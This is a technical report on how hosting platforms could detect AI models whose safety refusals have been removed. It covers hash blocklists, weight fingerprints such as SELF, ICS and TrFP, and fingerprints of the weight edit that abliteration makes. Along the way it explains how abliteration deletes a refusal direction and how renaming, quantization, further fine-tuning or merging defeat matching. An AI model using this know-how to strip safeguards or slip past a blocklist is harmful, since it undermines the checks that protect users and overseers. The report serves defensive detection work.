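University of Zurich researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic had collected data from Civitai for a study and found that the site had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. They gave 404 Media a spreadsheet of the deleted models' names, old links and hashes. The reporter entered these into the archivists' website and found over 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face, at most about one in ten of those deleted. Some of the rest may have been on Hugging Face without a link from the archive, and others may have been on other sites or never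 re-uploaded.

The case is good evidence against relying on names. A moderator who searched Hugging Face for suspicious titles would have found almost nothing, but renaming a model doesn't change the hashes of its files. If Hugging Face had compared the researchers' list with the hashes of files on its site, it could probably have found unaltered copies without the archivists' help.

It is weaker evidence that exact matching would work. 404 Media didn't hash the files on Hugging Face, so it never confirmed that they were identical to the ones Civitai had deleted. They probably were, because the archivists were copying in bulk and using hashes to track their copies. But the archivists had no reason to alter the files, since nobody was blocking uploads by hash. Someone facing a blocklist could change the metadata and upload the file again. Civitai's figure of 380 blocked uploads has the same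 limitation, because it includes only uploads that still matched.

Many of the Civitai models were LoRA adapters, which people share and use unmodified, so they were also easier to match than a language model would be. Language models are larger, and people routinely split, convert and quantize them, so a list of exact hashes would probably miss more copies even if nobody was trying to evade it.

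The archivists' website also shows a drawback of publishing hashes. Once somebody links the hashes to download pages, anyone with the list can use it to find the models. Thorn reduces that risk by sharing its dataset on request. The risk is smaller for stripped language models because most of their makers advertise them openly.

The copies remained on Hugging Face after the first investigation. *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a later article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that the public search tool still made them easy to find. It also noted that the material broke Hugging Face's own rules, so the site had grounds to remove it without any change in the law.

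American law requires something like exact matching for intimate images. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a platform that receives a valid request has 48 hours to remove an image and must make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. It is less clear whether rules written for images can also apply to models. British and American guidance treats data that can be converted into an image as equivalent to the image, but Mai and colleagues argue that this approach is harder to apply to a model than to a compressed file, where each stored item corresponds to one picture.

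### Language models have no equivalent list

No comparable hash list appears to exist for language models with their refusals removed. Thorn's categories apply only to image and video models, although it encourages readers to consider how its measures could help against other harms, such as terrorism and disinformation. Kale and colleagues treat identifying abliterated models as an open problem. Mai and colleagues say that there is no equivalent of image hashing even for taking down models made to produce intimate images of a particular person, and they suggest fingerprints that could still identify a model after someone has altered it.

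The open online catalogue of abliterated models includes file hashes, but it is a directory, and hosts would have to agree to use it as a blocklist. No host has published a test of such a list against its customers' uploads, so the number of customers who import a stripped model unchanged is unknown. A host could find out without refusing anyone by hashing the files it already stores and counting the matches.

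## Fingerprints computed from a model's whole weights

Changing a single number in a model's weights changes its exact hash, so recognising altered copies requires a fingerprint that changes only slightly when the weights change slightly. Researchers have built several such fingerprints for neural networks, mostly to help developers prove that someone else's product is a disguised copy of their own model. Each method converts a model into a description, usually much shorter than the weights, and scores how similar two descriptions are.

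### Perceptual hashes of image networks

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptual Hashing of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Model Copy Detection*, borrowed perceptual hashing from image search to find copies of a given model quickly among the thousands on sharing sites. They designed their hash for convolutional networks, which developers mostly use to recognise images, and tried it on a library of 3,565 models. Their software selects the most important weights, cuts them into segments, measures how far each segment departs from a bell curve and converts the measurements into a fixed number of bits. It then counts the positions at which two codes differ, according to the survey *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023).

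The bell-curve step assumes that the developer trained the network in a particular way. Other training settings can leave weights that don't follow a bell curve in the first place. Yang and Chen (2025), in *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping*, replaced the step with two statistics that work for any distribution. Their software works as follows:

1. It ranks the weights by absolute size and drops those below a cut-off, since small weights contribute little to the network's output.
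2. It joins the remaining weights into one long row and cuts the row into equal segments.
3. It computes the skewness $S$ and kurtosis $K$ of each segment.
4. It adds some numbers that describe the network's structure, such as how many convolutional layers it has.
5. It rounds all the results to bits and encrypts them with a secret key.

The two statistics are

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3, \qquad K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

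where $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the weights in the segment, $\mu$ is their mean and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. $S$ measures how lopsided the segment is, and $K$ how much of its spread comes from extreme values. Every weight in the segment contributes to both, so a slight change to each weight barely moves them. As with PhotoDNA and PDQ, the operator sets a threshold, and two models match if the distance between their codes is below it.

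A third design uses a neural network to choose the statistics. In *Graph-Embedded Structure-Aware Perceptual Hashing for Neural Network Protection and Piracy Detection*, Liu, Chen and colleagues trained one to produce similar 100-bit codes for a model and its copies, and dissimilar codes for different models. At their strictest threshold, it recognised every fine-tuned copy in the test and every copy with between 10% and 90% of its weights pruned (deleted). It wrongly matched 2.69% of randomly chosen pairs of different models, compared with 9.50% for an earlier method. Loosening the threshold raised the false matches to 10.45%.

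These results all come from image networks, which are far smaller than today's language models. Liu and colleagues leave language models to future work. The methods below were made for language models.

### HuRef: the weights themselves, and terms that survive rewriting

HuRef, which Zeng and colleagues presented in 2024, includes two measures. Parameter cosine similarity (PCS) is the simpler one. The software lays out all the weights of each model in one long row, in the same order, and computes the cosine of the angle between the rows:

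$$\mathrm{PCS}(A,B) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two rows. The result is 1 if the rows point in the same direction and close to 0 if the models are unrelated. The measure relies on a finding that this direction changes little after a model's initial training, as Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, explain.

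PCS doesn't compress anything, so an entry is as big as the model. Tang and colleagues give the size as about 28 gigabytes for Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and about 4 terabytes for Kimi K2, which has a trillion. A list keeper who shared PCS entries with hosts would in effect be sending them the stripped models.

PCS also fails if somebody rewrites the weights in an equivalent form. The product 6 × 4 stays the same if you double the first number and halve the second, and the same is true of many products in a language model. For example, someone can multiply the query matrix $W_Q$ in an attention step by an invertible matrix $C$, and the key matrix $W_K$ by the transposed inverse of $C$, without changing the model's output. Shuffling the order of the weights consistently throughout the model also leaves the output unchanged. Tang and colleagues shuffled Llama 3.1 8B in this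 way, and PCS between the shuffled copy and the original fell to 0.04.

HuRef's second measure, invariant terms cosine similarity (ICS), compares quantities that stay the same when someone rewrites the weights like this. One of them is

$$E \, W_Q W_K^{\top} E^{\top}$$

where $E$ holds the numbers with which the model represents a chosen set of tokens (words or pieces of words). The matrix $C$ cancels out in the middle, and any shuffling cancels out between $E$ and the other matrices. The software computes three such tables for each chosen layer, one of them from the feed-forward weights, and takes the cosine similarity between two models' tables. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, ICS between a model and its shuffled copy stayed at 1.00. They used 4,096 rare tokens and the last two layers, which gives an entry of 384 megabytes for a model of any size. Entries for the 3,471 originals in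 the 10a Labs count would fill about 1.4 terabytes.

### SELF: singular values and eigenvalues

The *SELF* method by Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) produces a much shorter fingerprint and needs no tokens. They consider the tokens a weakness of ICS, because somebody who wants to claim an unrelated model can search for tokens that make it look like a copy. They did this with Llama 2 7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B, and raised the similarity from 28% to 95%. A list keeper using ICS could avoid the problem by fixing the tokens in advance.

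SELF uses the query and key matrices of a model's first eight layers and multiplies each pair in two ways:

$$X_\sigma = W_Q W_K^{\top}, \qquad X_\lambda = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

The software takes the 256 largest singular values of $X_\sigma$, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches space along its main directions. It also takes the 256 largest eigenvalues of $X_\lambda$, the factors by which a matrix scales the directions it doesn't turn. Neither set changes under the rewriting that defeats PCS. The software scales each set to a standard length and stacks the results from the eight layers into a table of 4,096 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes.

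The method compares two models by adding up the absolute differences between their tables, and classes them as related if the total is below 24. In the main test, models descended from Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 2 7B were at most 21 away from their ancestor, and independently trained models were at least 34 away.

The fingerprint is stable because of a result known as Weyl's inequality. If someone adds a change $\Delta M$ to a matrix $M$, no singular value $\sigma_i$ can move by more than the size of the change:

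$$\lvert \sigma_i(M+\Delta M) - \sigma_i(M) \rvert \le \lVert \Delta M \rVert_2$$

Zhang, Xu and Zheng also ran SELF on LeafBench, a benchmark of 65 models from seven families. It identified whether two models were related with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 98.3% for ICS. They chose the threshold of 24 partly because it gave the best accuracy there, so the figure is slightly inflated, but any threshold from 22 to 26 kept accuracy above 99%. The main error was missing a merge that contained only a little of TinyLlama, a small open model, which the other methods also missed.

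### The spectral fingerprint

In October 2026, He, Chen and colleagues published an even shorter fingerprint in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*. It reduces a whole model to eight numbers. Stored at 32 bits each, they take up 32 bytes, the same as a SHA-256 hash.

The method uses only the gate matrix of each layer. The software finds the matrix's largest singular values, 128 of them by default, and divides each by their total, which gives shares $p_1$ to $p_{128}$ that add up to 1. It then computes

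$$f = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{128} p_i \log p_i\right)$$

which says how many directions the matrix effectively uses. If all 128 singular values were equal, $f$ would be 128, and if one of them dwarfed the rest, $f$ would be close to 1. The software splits the layers into eight groups from the bottom of the model to the top and averages $f$ within each group. To compare two models, it computes the squared correlation between their rows of eight numbers. A score near 1 means that the numbers follow the same pattern from bottom to top.

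In a first test of 29 pairs, related models scored at least 0.91 and unrelated ones at most 0.23. The separation was less clean in a larger test of 120 pairs. With 64 singular values per matrix and a threshold of 0.9, the method recognised 90% of the related pairs but also matched 4 of the 90 unrelated ones. Unrelated models can easily match by chance when only eight numbers are compared, and He and colleagues say they have not yet studied false matches in large collections. A host that compared every upload with thousands of entries would have many chances of a false match.

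### Fingerprints that need the model to run

Other methods feed the model some text and record what happens inside it. The host needs a machine large enough to run the uploaded model, but the fingerprint depends less on how the weights are arranged.

Tang and colleagues' method, TrFP, runs 200 short texts through the model. For each text, it records how far each layer moves the internal activity, how that movement differs from the previous layer's, and how far the activity has moved in total. The fingerprint is less than 0.3 megabytes. Tang and colleagues tested 14 source models against 56 candidates from seven families, and TrFP correctly classified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated pairs.

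*ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". The method records how the model's attention shifts between the two sentences and summarises the shift in each attention unit with three singular values. With 60 pairs, this takes about five minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one high-end consumer graphics card.

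Run-time methods have done badly in independent tests. The AttnDiff team reported scores below 0.22 for unrelated model families, but when Tang and colleagues ran the method, unrelated models averaged 0.75, and only 28.6% of unrelated pairs fell below the threshold of 0.5. An older method called REEF, which compares internal activity directly, scored no unrelated pair below that threshold. Tang and colleagues trace part of the trouble to the similarity score that both methods use. With 200 texts and 8,192 numbers per text, it gave 0.976 for two sets of random numbers. A corrected version gave 0.001, but unrelated language models still averaged 0.69, probably because models that learn from similar text develop similar internal activity. TrFP is new, and its perfect score was reported by its designers.

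Unlike the rest, *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fingerprint meant to reveal tampering with a model's safety training as well as to identify the model's family. The fingerprint is a single vector tied to that training, and a host can shorten it to a 512-bit code. Detecting tampering could help a host find stripped models, but it wouldn't identify which listed derivative a model is.

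### What survives alteration

The table shows how the methods scored on models altered in ordinary ways. The PCS, ICS and TrFP figures and AttnDiff's quantization result come from Tang and colleagues, except that the PCS and ICS figures for merging come from the AttnDiff paper. The remaining figures come from each method's own designers. The first three altered models descend from Llama 2 7B. SELF measures distance, so lower is better, and for the other methods higher is better.

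| Method and match rule | Light fine-tuning: Vicuna-1.5-7B | Heavy fine-tuning: CodeLlama-7B | Pruning: Sheared-Llama-1.3B | Quantization | Merging: EvoLLM-JP-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS, at least 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.53 | 0.02 | Cannot compare GPTQ files | 0.999 |
| ICS, at least 0.5 | 0.994 | 0.02 | 0.29 | Unstable on one of three models | 0.999 |
| SELF, below 24 | 0.86 | 12.7 | 16.8 | 0.004 (Qwen2.5-7B), 0.016 (Llama 2 7B) | 2.1 to 2.2 |
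| Spectral, at least 0.9 | 1.00 (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 0.97 (Qwen2.5-Coder-7B) | 0.92 (Mistral 7B, cut from 32 layers to 26) | 0.93 (4-bit), 0.91 (8-bit) | Not tested |
| TrFP, at least 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.88 on average | 0.81 on average |
| AttnDiff, at least 0.25 | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.994 | Stable on three models | 0.96 to 1.00 |

PCS and ICS work well after light fine-tuning but fail after heavy fine-tuning. Vicuna's developers trained Llama 2 on another 370 million tokens, and both measures stayed above 0.99. CodeLlama went through about 500 billion tokens of further training, and Llemma, a mathematics model, about 700 billion. PCS fell to 0.53 for CodeLlama and 0.51 for Llemma, and ICS fell to 0.02 for both. PCS also fails after structured pruning, which removes whole rows and columns of weights, because the remaining weights no longer line up with the original model's.

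Research teams report different sizes for the drop. For ICS on CodeLlama, Tang and colleagues report 0.02 and the AttnDiff paper 0.51, while Zhang, Xu and Zheng quote 0.26 from an earlier study. The gap is wider for PCS on WizardMath, a model with only light further training, where the same three sources give 0.9996, 0.9965 and 0.025. One possible cause is a change to the vocabulary. If a developer adds one token, every later number in the long row shifts, and a comparison that ignores this matches up the wrong weights. Tang and colleagues say they aligned the weights first. A host would have to do the same, or it could miss an obvious copy.

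Heavy fine-tuning matters less for a blocklist than for an ownership dispute. Abliteration involves no further training, and people who strip models by fine-tuning spend a few hundred dollars, far less than it costs to train on 500 billion tokens. If somebody strips CodeLlama, the list keeper can store a reference fingerprint for CodeLlama and compare the stripped model with it.

The quantization figures need checking before anyone relies on them. SELF gave the 4-bit and 8-bit copies of Qwen2.5-7B the same distance, 0.0041, and both copies of Llama 2 7B 0.0156. Rounding to 4 bits is much coarser than rounding to 8, so the distances should differ. Since they don't, the test may not have compared the rounded weights. In the spectral test, the 8-bit copy scored slightly worse than the 4-bit one, which is also unexpected.

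The merged model EvoLLM-JP-7B combines three models that all descend from Mistral 7B, so a high score with each parent may only reflect their common ancestor. The AttnDiff paper includes a harder case, FuseLLM-7B, which started from the weights of Llama 2 and learned from the outputs of OpenLLaMA and MPT. Its PCS was 0.9997 with Llama 2, 0.02 with OpenLLaMA and 0 with MPT.

### A match with a stripped model is also a match with the original

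These tools were built to prove ownership, so a fingerprint is meant to match every descendant of a developer's model, whatever a copier did to it. Yang and Chen formally require a hash to stay stable through fine-tuning and pruning. In the tests, matching a base model with its medical or programming version counts as a success, but for a blocklist of stripped models the same match is an error.

A worked example shows how little abliteration changes the weights. Take a matrix that writes into the internal activity of Llama 2 7B, where the activity consists of $d = 4{,}096$ numbers. Abliteration deletes what the matrix writes along one direction out of 4,096 and leaves the rest alone. The energy of a matrix is the sum of the squares of its entries, and its size is the square root of that. If the energy is spread evenly over the directions, the deleted part $\Delta W$ has $1/4{,}096$ of it,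 so that

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert}{\lVert W \rVert} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{4096}} = \frac{1}{64} \approx 1.6\%$$

and the cosine similarity between the matrix before and after is

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{4096}} \approx 0.9999$$

The energy may not be spread evenly, but if the refusal direction had ten times its even share, the change would be 4.9% of the matrix's size and the cosine similarity would still be 0.9988.

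Over the whole model, the difference is smaller still. The matrices that abliteration usually edits hold about 29% of Llama 2 7B's weights. If energy were spread evenly across all the weights, PCS between the original and the abliterated copy would be about 0.99996. Tang and colleagues measured 0.998 between Llama 2 7B and a version fine-tuned on financial text. By this measure, the harmless finance model is roughly 50 times as far from the original as the abliterated copy would be. Any threshold that flagged close variants of the abliterated copy would also flag Llama 2 itself.

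Quantization makes a tighter threshold impossible. If the weights follow a bell curve, the common four-bit scheme that rounds them in groups of 32 produces errors of roughly 9% of a matrix's size, more than five times the change that abliteration makes. So a fingerprint that still matches a listed model after four-bit rounding has to tolerate changes much larger than the difference between that model and the original. Abliteration changes the weights in a distinctive pattern that rounding errors lack, but a score for the weights as a whole doesn't capture it.

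Zhang, Xu and Zheng happened to include an abliterated model in their tests. They measured how far several descendants of Qwen2.5-7B were from that base model:

| Descendant of Qwen2.5-7B | SELF distance |
|---|---|
| Instruct, the developer's own chat version | 0.6330 |
| An abliterated version | 0.6330 |
| A medical version | 0.6833 |
| Math, the developer's mathematics version | 13.2143 |
| Coder, the developer's programming version | 20.9766 |

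The abliterated version and the developer's chat version have the same distance to four decimal places, probably because somebody made the abliterated version from the chat version by editing only the matrices that write into the internal activity. SELF uses only query and key matrices, which the edit didn't touch. If a host listed the abliterated model's fingerprint and applied the threshold of 24, it would also refuse the chat version, the medical version and probably the other two. With a threshold near zero, the host would accept the medical version but still refuse the chat version, the one most customers would want.

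To trace ancestry more reliably, SELF uses a model's query and key matrices and leaves out the value and output matrices, where an abliteration would show. The paper compared the two pairs by measuring the gap between the most distant related model and the nearest unrelated one. The gap was 11.3 with query and key matrices. With value and output matrices it was −8.1, so some unrelated models were closer than some related ones. The paper explains the choice by pointing out that value and output matrices determine what a layer writes, which later training tends to change.

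The spectral fingerprint should have the same limitation. Gate matrices read from the model's internal activity but don't write to it, so ordinary abliteration would leave all eight numbers unchanged. He and colleagues didn't test an abliterated model. Fine-tuning a model to comply alters the gate matrices, but so does harmless fine-tuning. Qwen's chat version scored 1.0000 against its base model.

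### Naming the base model

A host can still use these fingerprints to find out which base model an upload came from. Customers don't always state the origin, and those with something to hide have a reason to omit it. The host would need reference fingerprints only for published base models, which are far fewer than their derivatives. It could then compare the upload with just the blocklist entries for the matching base model.

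SELF suits this job better than the others because its fingerprint is small, the host doesn't have to run the model, and it separates related from unrelated models by a wide margin. PCS could then confirm the result for full-precision uploads, since the host can download the published base model and compare the weights directly. If no reference is close, the upload may descend from a base model the host hasn't recorded, or somebody may have changed it drastically, and the host would have to ask the customer. The fingerprint adds nothing when a customer uploads only an adapter, because the customer has to name the base model for the host to run it.

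The host also needs the exact version of the base model. Developers often publish a plain version and a chat version, and subtracting the wrong one would mix the developer's own chat training into the result. SELF's fingerprint can help identify the right version because abliteration barely changes it. An abliterated copy of Qwen's chat version should be at a distance of almost 0 from that version and 0.63 from the plain one, so the nearer version would be the right one to subtract. A fine-tuned model would be some distance from both, so the choice would be less certain, particularly if its maker had also merged it with other models.

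## Fingerprints of the edit that removed the refusals

Once a host knows which published model an upload came from, it can subtract that model's weights and look only at what somebody changed. The difference is the edit, ΔW:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{upload}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

A list keeper would calculate the edit for every stripped model it confirmed and store a compact description of it, the edit fingerprint. The check at import would have four steps:

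1. The host works out the base model, for example with one of the whole-weight methods.
2. It subtracts the base model's weights from the upload's.
3. It compresses the result with the same procedure that the list keeper used.
4. It computes the cosine similarity between the compressed edit and each stored edit for that base model.

Subtracting the original model's weights from a suspect model's weights distinguishes an abliterated copy from the original, which whole-weight fingerprints cannot do. The difference is zero if the suspect is the original, and contains only the changes made by abliteration if it is an abliterated copy.

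Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, describe a tool that traces the ancestry of models on Hugging Face. By comparing whole weights, it misclassified Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a community fine-tune, as Llama 2 in a different number format. The cosine similarity between the two models' weights was 0.9998. Bin Adil and Aamir concluded that distinguishing a fine-tune from a format change would require a test on the difference between the weights.

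Some evidence also suggests that an edit reflects its maker's goal. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) extract the strongest directions of ΔW in each layer and claim that these encode the main capabilities that fine-tuning added. They use the directions to monitor and steer a fine-tuned model, not to recognise copies of it.

### What abliteration leaves behind

The formulas in this part and the next two are derivations, not published results, and nobody appears to have tested them on stripped models. They assume the host subtracted the exact model the maker started from.

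Let $W$ be a matrix that writes into the model's internal activity, and let $r$ be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Abliteration replaces $W$ with $W - r r^{\top} W$, so the edit is

$$\Delta W = -\,r\,r^{\top} W$$

The product $r^{\top}W$ is a row of numbers that measure how strongly each of the matrix's inputs writes along $r$. Multiplying $r$ by this row gives a rank-one matrix, meaning that every column is a multiple of $r$. Such a matrix takes few numbers to describe. If a maker deleted one direction from 64 matrices of Llama 2 7B, about 490,000 numbers would describe the whole edit exactly, although the model has 7 billion weights.

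Now suppose that two people abliterate the same model separately and find directions $a$ and $b$. The similarity of their edits to one matrix is

$$\cos(\Delta W_a, \Delta W_b) = (a\cdot b)\,\cos(W^{\top}a,\; W^{\top}b) \approx (a\cdot b)^2$$

The approximation holds if the matrix's energy is spread evenly over directions, which the earlier estimate that abliteration changes a matrix by 1.6% also assumes. Directions with a similarity of 0.9 give edits with a similarity of 0.81, and directions at 0.5 give 0.25. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found a similarity of about 0.21 between two refusal directions, which would give edits with a similarity of 0.04.

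Two makers who follow the same recipe with similar prompts will probably find nearly the same direction, so their edits would match. This would do little harm, since both models are stripped and one entry might cover several such models. But the match would not prove that one model is a copy of the other.

Abliteration tools vary the recipe in ways that matter for matching. Some delete the refusal direction only partly, and more in some layers than in others. This doesn't alter the similarity within any single matrix, because a weaker edit still points the same way, so the host should compare matrix by matrix and then average. Some tools delete several directions at once. If both edits delete $k$ directions, at right angles to one another, the similarity becomes

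$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(a_i\cdot b_j)^2$$

Two edits that each delete four directions, with one in common and the others unrelated, would match at 0.25.

The host should also keep the sign of the cosine. Someone who strengthens a model's refusals by amplifying what it writes along $r$ makes the same edit with the sign reversed, and would score −1 against the listed abliteration.

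No comparable formula exists for models stripped by fine-tuning. Their edits depend on the training data, the settings and the random starting point, so the only way to know how similar two edits are is to measure them.

### Storing an edit in 20 kilobytes

A fingerprint has to be small and work for both fine-tuned and abliterated models, and a random projection meets both requirements. The list keeper and the hosts agree on a random recipe that assigns each weight position a plus or minus sign and one of 10,000 buckets. The software goes through the edit once, adding each number to its bucket or subtracting it according to the sign, and the 10,000 totals are the fingerprint. Since everyone uses the same recipe, the cosine between two fingerprints is close to the cosine between the full edits.

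The typical error is about one divided by the square root of the number of buckets:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} = 0.01$$

Two unrelated edits would score around 0, give or take 0.01, provided that a few weights don't dominate the edit. At 16 bits each, the 10,000 numbers take up 20 kilobytes. Fingerprints for all 3,471 originals in the 10a Labs count would fill about 70 megabytes, compared with 1.4 terabytes for the ICS tables.

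A fingerprint like this may reveal more than an image hash does. If the maker deleted the same direction from every matrix, that direction has only 4,096 unknown numbers in Llama 2 7B. Someone with the base model, the recipe and the 10,000 totals might in principle solve for it. This would disclose little, because anyone can find a refusal direction with published methods, but the list keeper couldn't promise that the fingerprints reveal nothing.

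Sampling can also shrink the comparison. Bin Adil and Aamir read short runs of weights at positions that depend only on a matrix's role, layer and size. Any two models with the same architecture are therefore sampled at the same positions, so subtracting one set of samples from the other gives a sample of the edit. Their tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model, instead of about 15 gigabytes, in about two minutes. The stored samples take up roughly 1.5 megabytes, far more than 20 kilobytes, but a host could use them without keeping a full copy of every base model.

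### How later changes weaken a match

Suppose that someone downloads a listed model, trains it further and uploads the result. The upload's edit is now the listed edit plus a new change. If the new change is $\rho$ times as large as the listed edit and unrelated to it, the similarity falls to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}$$

This gives 0.71 if the new change is as large as the listed edit ($\rho = 1$), 0.32 if it is three times as large, and 0.10 if it is ten times as large.

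Realistic values of $\rho$ vary widely. The similarity of 0.9998 between Nous-Hermes and Llama 2 implies that fine-tuning changed the weights by about 2% of their size. Abliteration changes them by 1.6%, so $\rho$ is about 1.3 and the match falls to about 0.6.

Developers' own chat training gives a useful upper range for how far further training might move a model's weights. In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, Wang (2026) measured how far chat training moved eight models from their base versions. For four of them, the table calculates what would happen if somebody trained an abliterated copy further by the same amount. The last three columns are estimates, which assume that the energy is evenly spread and that Wang's averages, taken over all the matrices in a layer, also hold for the edited ones.

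| Model | Change from chat training | Change from abliteration | $\rho$ | Match after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.6% | 1.6% | 0.4 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 1.7% | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% | 1.6% | 2.9 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.6% | 2.2% | 7.1 | 0.14 |

Much heavier training would almost erase the match. Wang measured differences of 30% or more between Qwen's plain versions and its programming and mathematics versions, which the developer trained on large amounts of extra text. Further training on that scale would push the match below 0.1.

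The host should compare only the matrices that the listed edit changed. Abliteration usually edits about 29% of Llama 2 7B's weights, while Wang found that chat training changes practically every matrix. If the host compared the whole model, changes from further training in the other 71% of the weights would make $\rho$ about 1.9 times as large, and a score of 0.71 would drop to 0.47.

Quantization is the case that matters most, because most copies in circulation are quantized. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a common four-bit file of Mistral 7B with the full-precision model and measured a cosine similarity of 0.998. That implies rounding errors of

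$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{0.998^2}-1} \approx 6.3\%$$

of the weights' size, about four times the 1.6% that abliteration would change. If the rounding errors are unrelated to the edit, a four-bit copy of a listed abliteration would match its entry at

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+4^2}} \approx 0.24$$

With the coarser scheme that produces errors of 9%, the figure would be 0.17. A four-bit copy of the unmodified Mistral model would differ from the original only by rounding errors, which would score about 0 against the entry, give or take 0.01. The edit is still easy to detect under noise four times its size because the noise should not line up with the edit's direction. Before making the comparison, the host would have to convert the file back to ordinary numbers and undo any reordering. Bin Adil and Aamir found that one popular conversion program rearranges the rows of the query and key matrices in Llama-type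 models.

Merges follow the same arithmetic, because averaging two models also averages their edits. An equal merge of a listed model and a harmless fine-tune of the same base, with edits of the same size, would match the entry at 0.71. Bin Adil and Aamir recovered the recipes of merges from their samples by finding the mixture of known models, with shares that add up to 1, that best reproduces the merged one. For Monarch-7B, a merge of three models whose maker published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, they estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

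A list keeper could use the same calculation to look for listed models among a merge's ingredients, but would have to guess which models to test. When Bin Adil and Aamir left one model's true parent out of the candidates, the calculation assigned a share of 0.44 to a more distant ancestor.

### Why chance is the wrong yardstick

Two fine-tunes of one base model can have a lot in common even when nobody copied anything. A score of 0.10 is therefore not necessarily overwhelming evidence of copying, even if unrelated edits score only 0.01 by chance.

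The best measurements come from image models. Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, trained 168 adapters for seven image-recognition models, covering eight tasks with three separate runs each. They then measured the cosine similarity between the edits:

| What the two adapters share | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Base model and task, in separate training runs | 0.424 |
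| Base model only | 0.014 |
| Task only | 0.0002 |

Separate training runs on the same data resemble each other because they start from the same model. At the beginning of training, the change to the weights that would improve the model fastest is the same for every run. Each run moves partly in that direction, whatever its random starting values.

Kawamoto and colleagues also tested whether they could recognise a known adapter in a compressed sum of two, four or seven adapters. The scores perfectly separated sums that contained the adapter from sums that lacked it. They then replaced the missing adapter in the comparison sums with a separately trained one for the same base model and task. With a threshold meant to allow 5% false matches, the best score found the known adapter in only 52% of the sums that contained it.

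That best score was a cosine, which divides by the size of the whole edit, so unrelated training dilutes it. In theory, a host could avoid this by measuring only how much of the listed edit an upload contains, which unrelated training doesn't change. But the unscaled score that Kawamoto and colleagues tried did worse, at 30%.

These were small adapters for classifying pictures, and the figures may not carry over to language models. The closest evidence for language models comes from Bin Adil and Aamir. They regard edits from different training runs as nearly unrelated in general, but they found a correlation of 0.987 between the edits in two of the three models merged to make Monarch-7B, both descended from Mistral 7B. A host that had put one of the two on its blocklist would almost certainly have refused the other.

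Shared training history can produce such a score. *ACLArena* (2026) describes Qwen3-8B-Base trained on four subjects in sequence. The edits after each stage, measured from the original base model, look alike because each later edit contains all the earlier ones. With the shared part removed, the similarities between the four subjects' contributions were at most 0.004.

A list keeper could make the same mistake by subtracting the wrong version of the base model. Take an abliterated copy of the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. If the list keeper subtracts the plain version, the stored edit consists of the developer's chat training (4.5% of the weights' size) plus the abliteration (1.6%). Suppose a customer uploads the unmodified chat version and the host also subtracts the plain one. The remaining edit is the chat training alone, and if this is unrelated to the abliteration, it matches the entry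 at

$$\frac{4.5}{\sqrt{4.5^2+1.6^2}} \approx 0.94$$

The host would refuse the developer's own chat model. An error on the host's side does less damage, because the host might miss a stripped model but wouldn't refuse the clean one. If the entry contains only the abliteration but the host subtracts the plain version from a stripped upload, the chat training acts like further tuning and lowers the match to about 0.33.

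The threshold therefore has to come from real harmless fine-tunes of each base model. The list keeper would score a large number of them against every entry and set the threshold above nearly all the scores. The higher the threshold, the less unrelated change a listed model can contain and still match. If harmless models score up to 0.4, a listed model stops matching once somebody adds an unrelated change 2.3 times as large as the edit, and none of the four-bit copies, which score 0.24, would match.

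Abliteration may allow a lower threshold than fine-tuning, since people making harmless fine-tunes have little reason to delete the refusal direction. A model stripped by fine-tuning is harder to fingerprint because its maker may have mixed harmful examples with a popular dataset of ordinary conversations. Harmless models trained on the same conversations could then resemble it.

### An audit for removed refusals

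*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) is the only study of ΔW on a sizeable set of real stripped models. It addresses a related question, whether a platform without a list of known cases can tell that a model's refusals have been removed. The audit compares the upload with a trusted reference, either a clean copy of its base model or a close relative, and combines two measurements.

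One measurement uses the weights. For the matrices that write into the internal activity, in the middle third of the layers, Hurtado computes

$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of ΔW and $\sigma_1$ is the largest. $E_1$ is the share of the edit's energy that lies along its single strongest direction. For a pure abliteration, ΔW has rank one and $E_1$ is 1. For an edit spread over many directions, it is close to 0.

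The other measurement requires running the model. Hurtado gives it harmful and harmless requests, measures the gap between its internal activity on the two along the refusal direction, and divides that by the same gap in the reference. The result is near 1 for an intact model and falls towards 0 as the refusals disappear.

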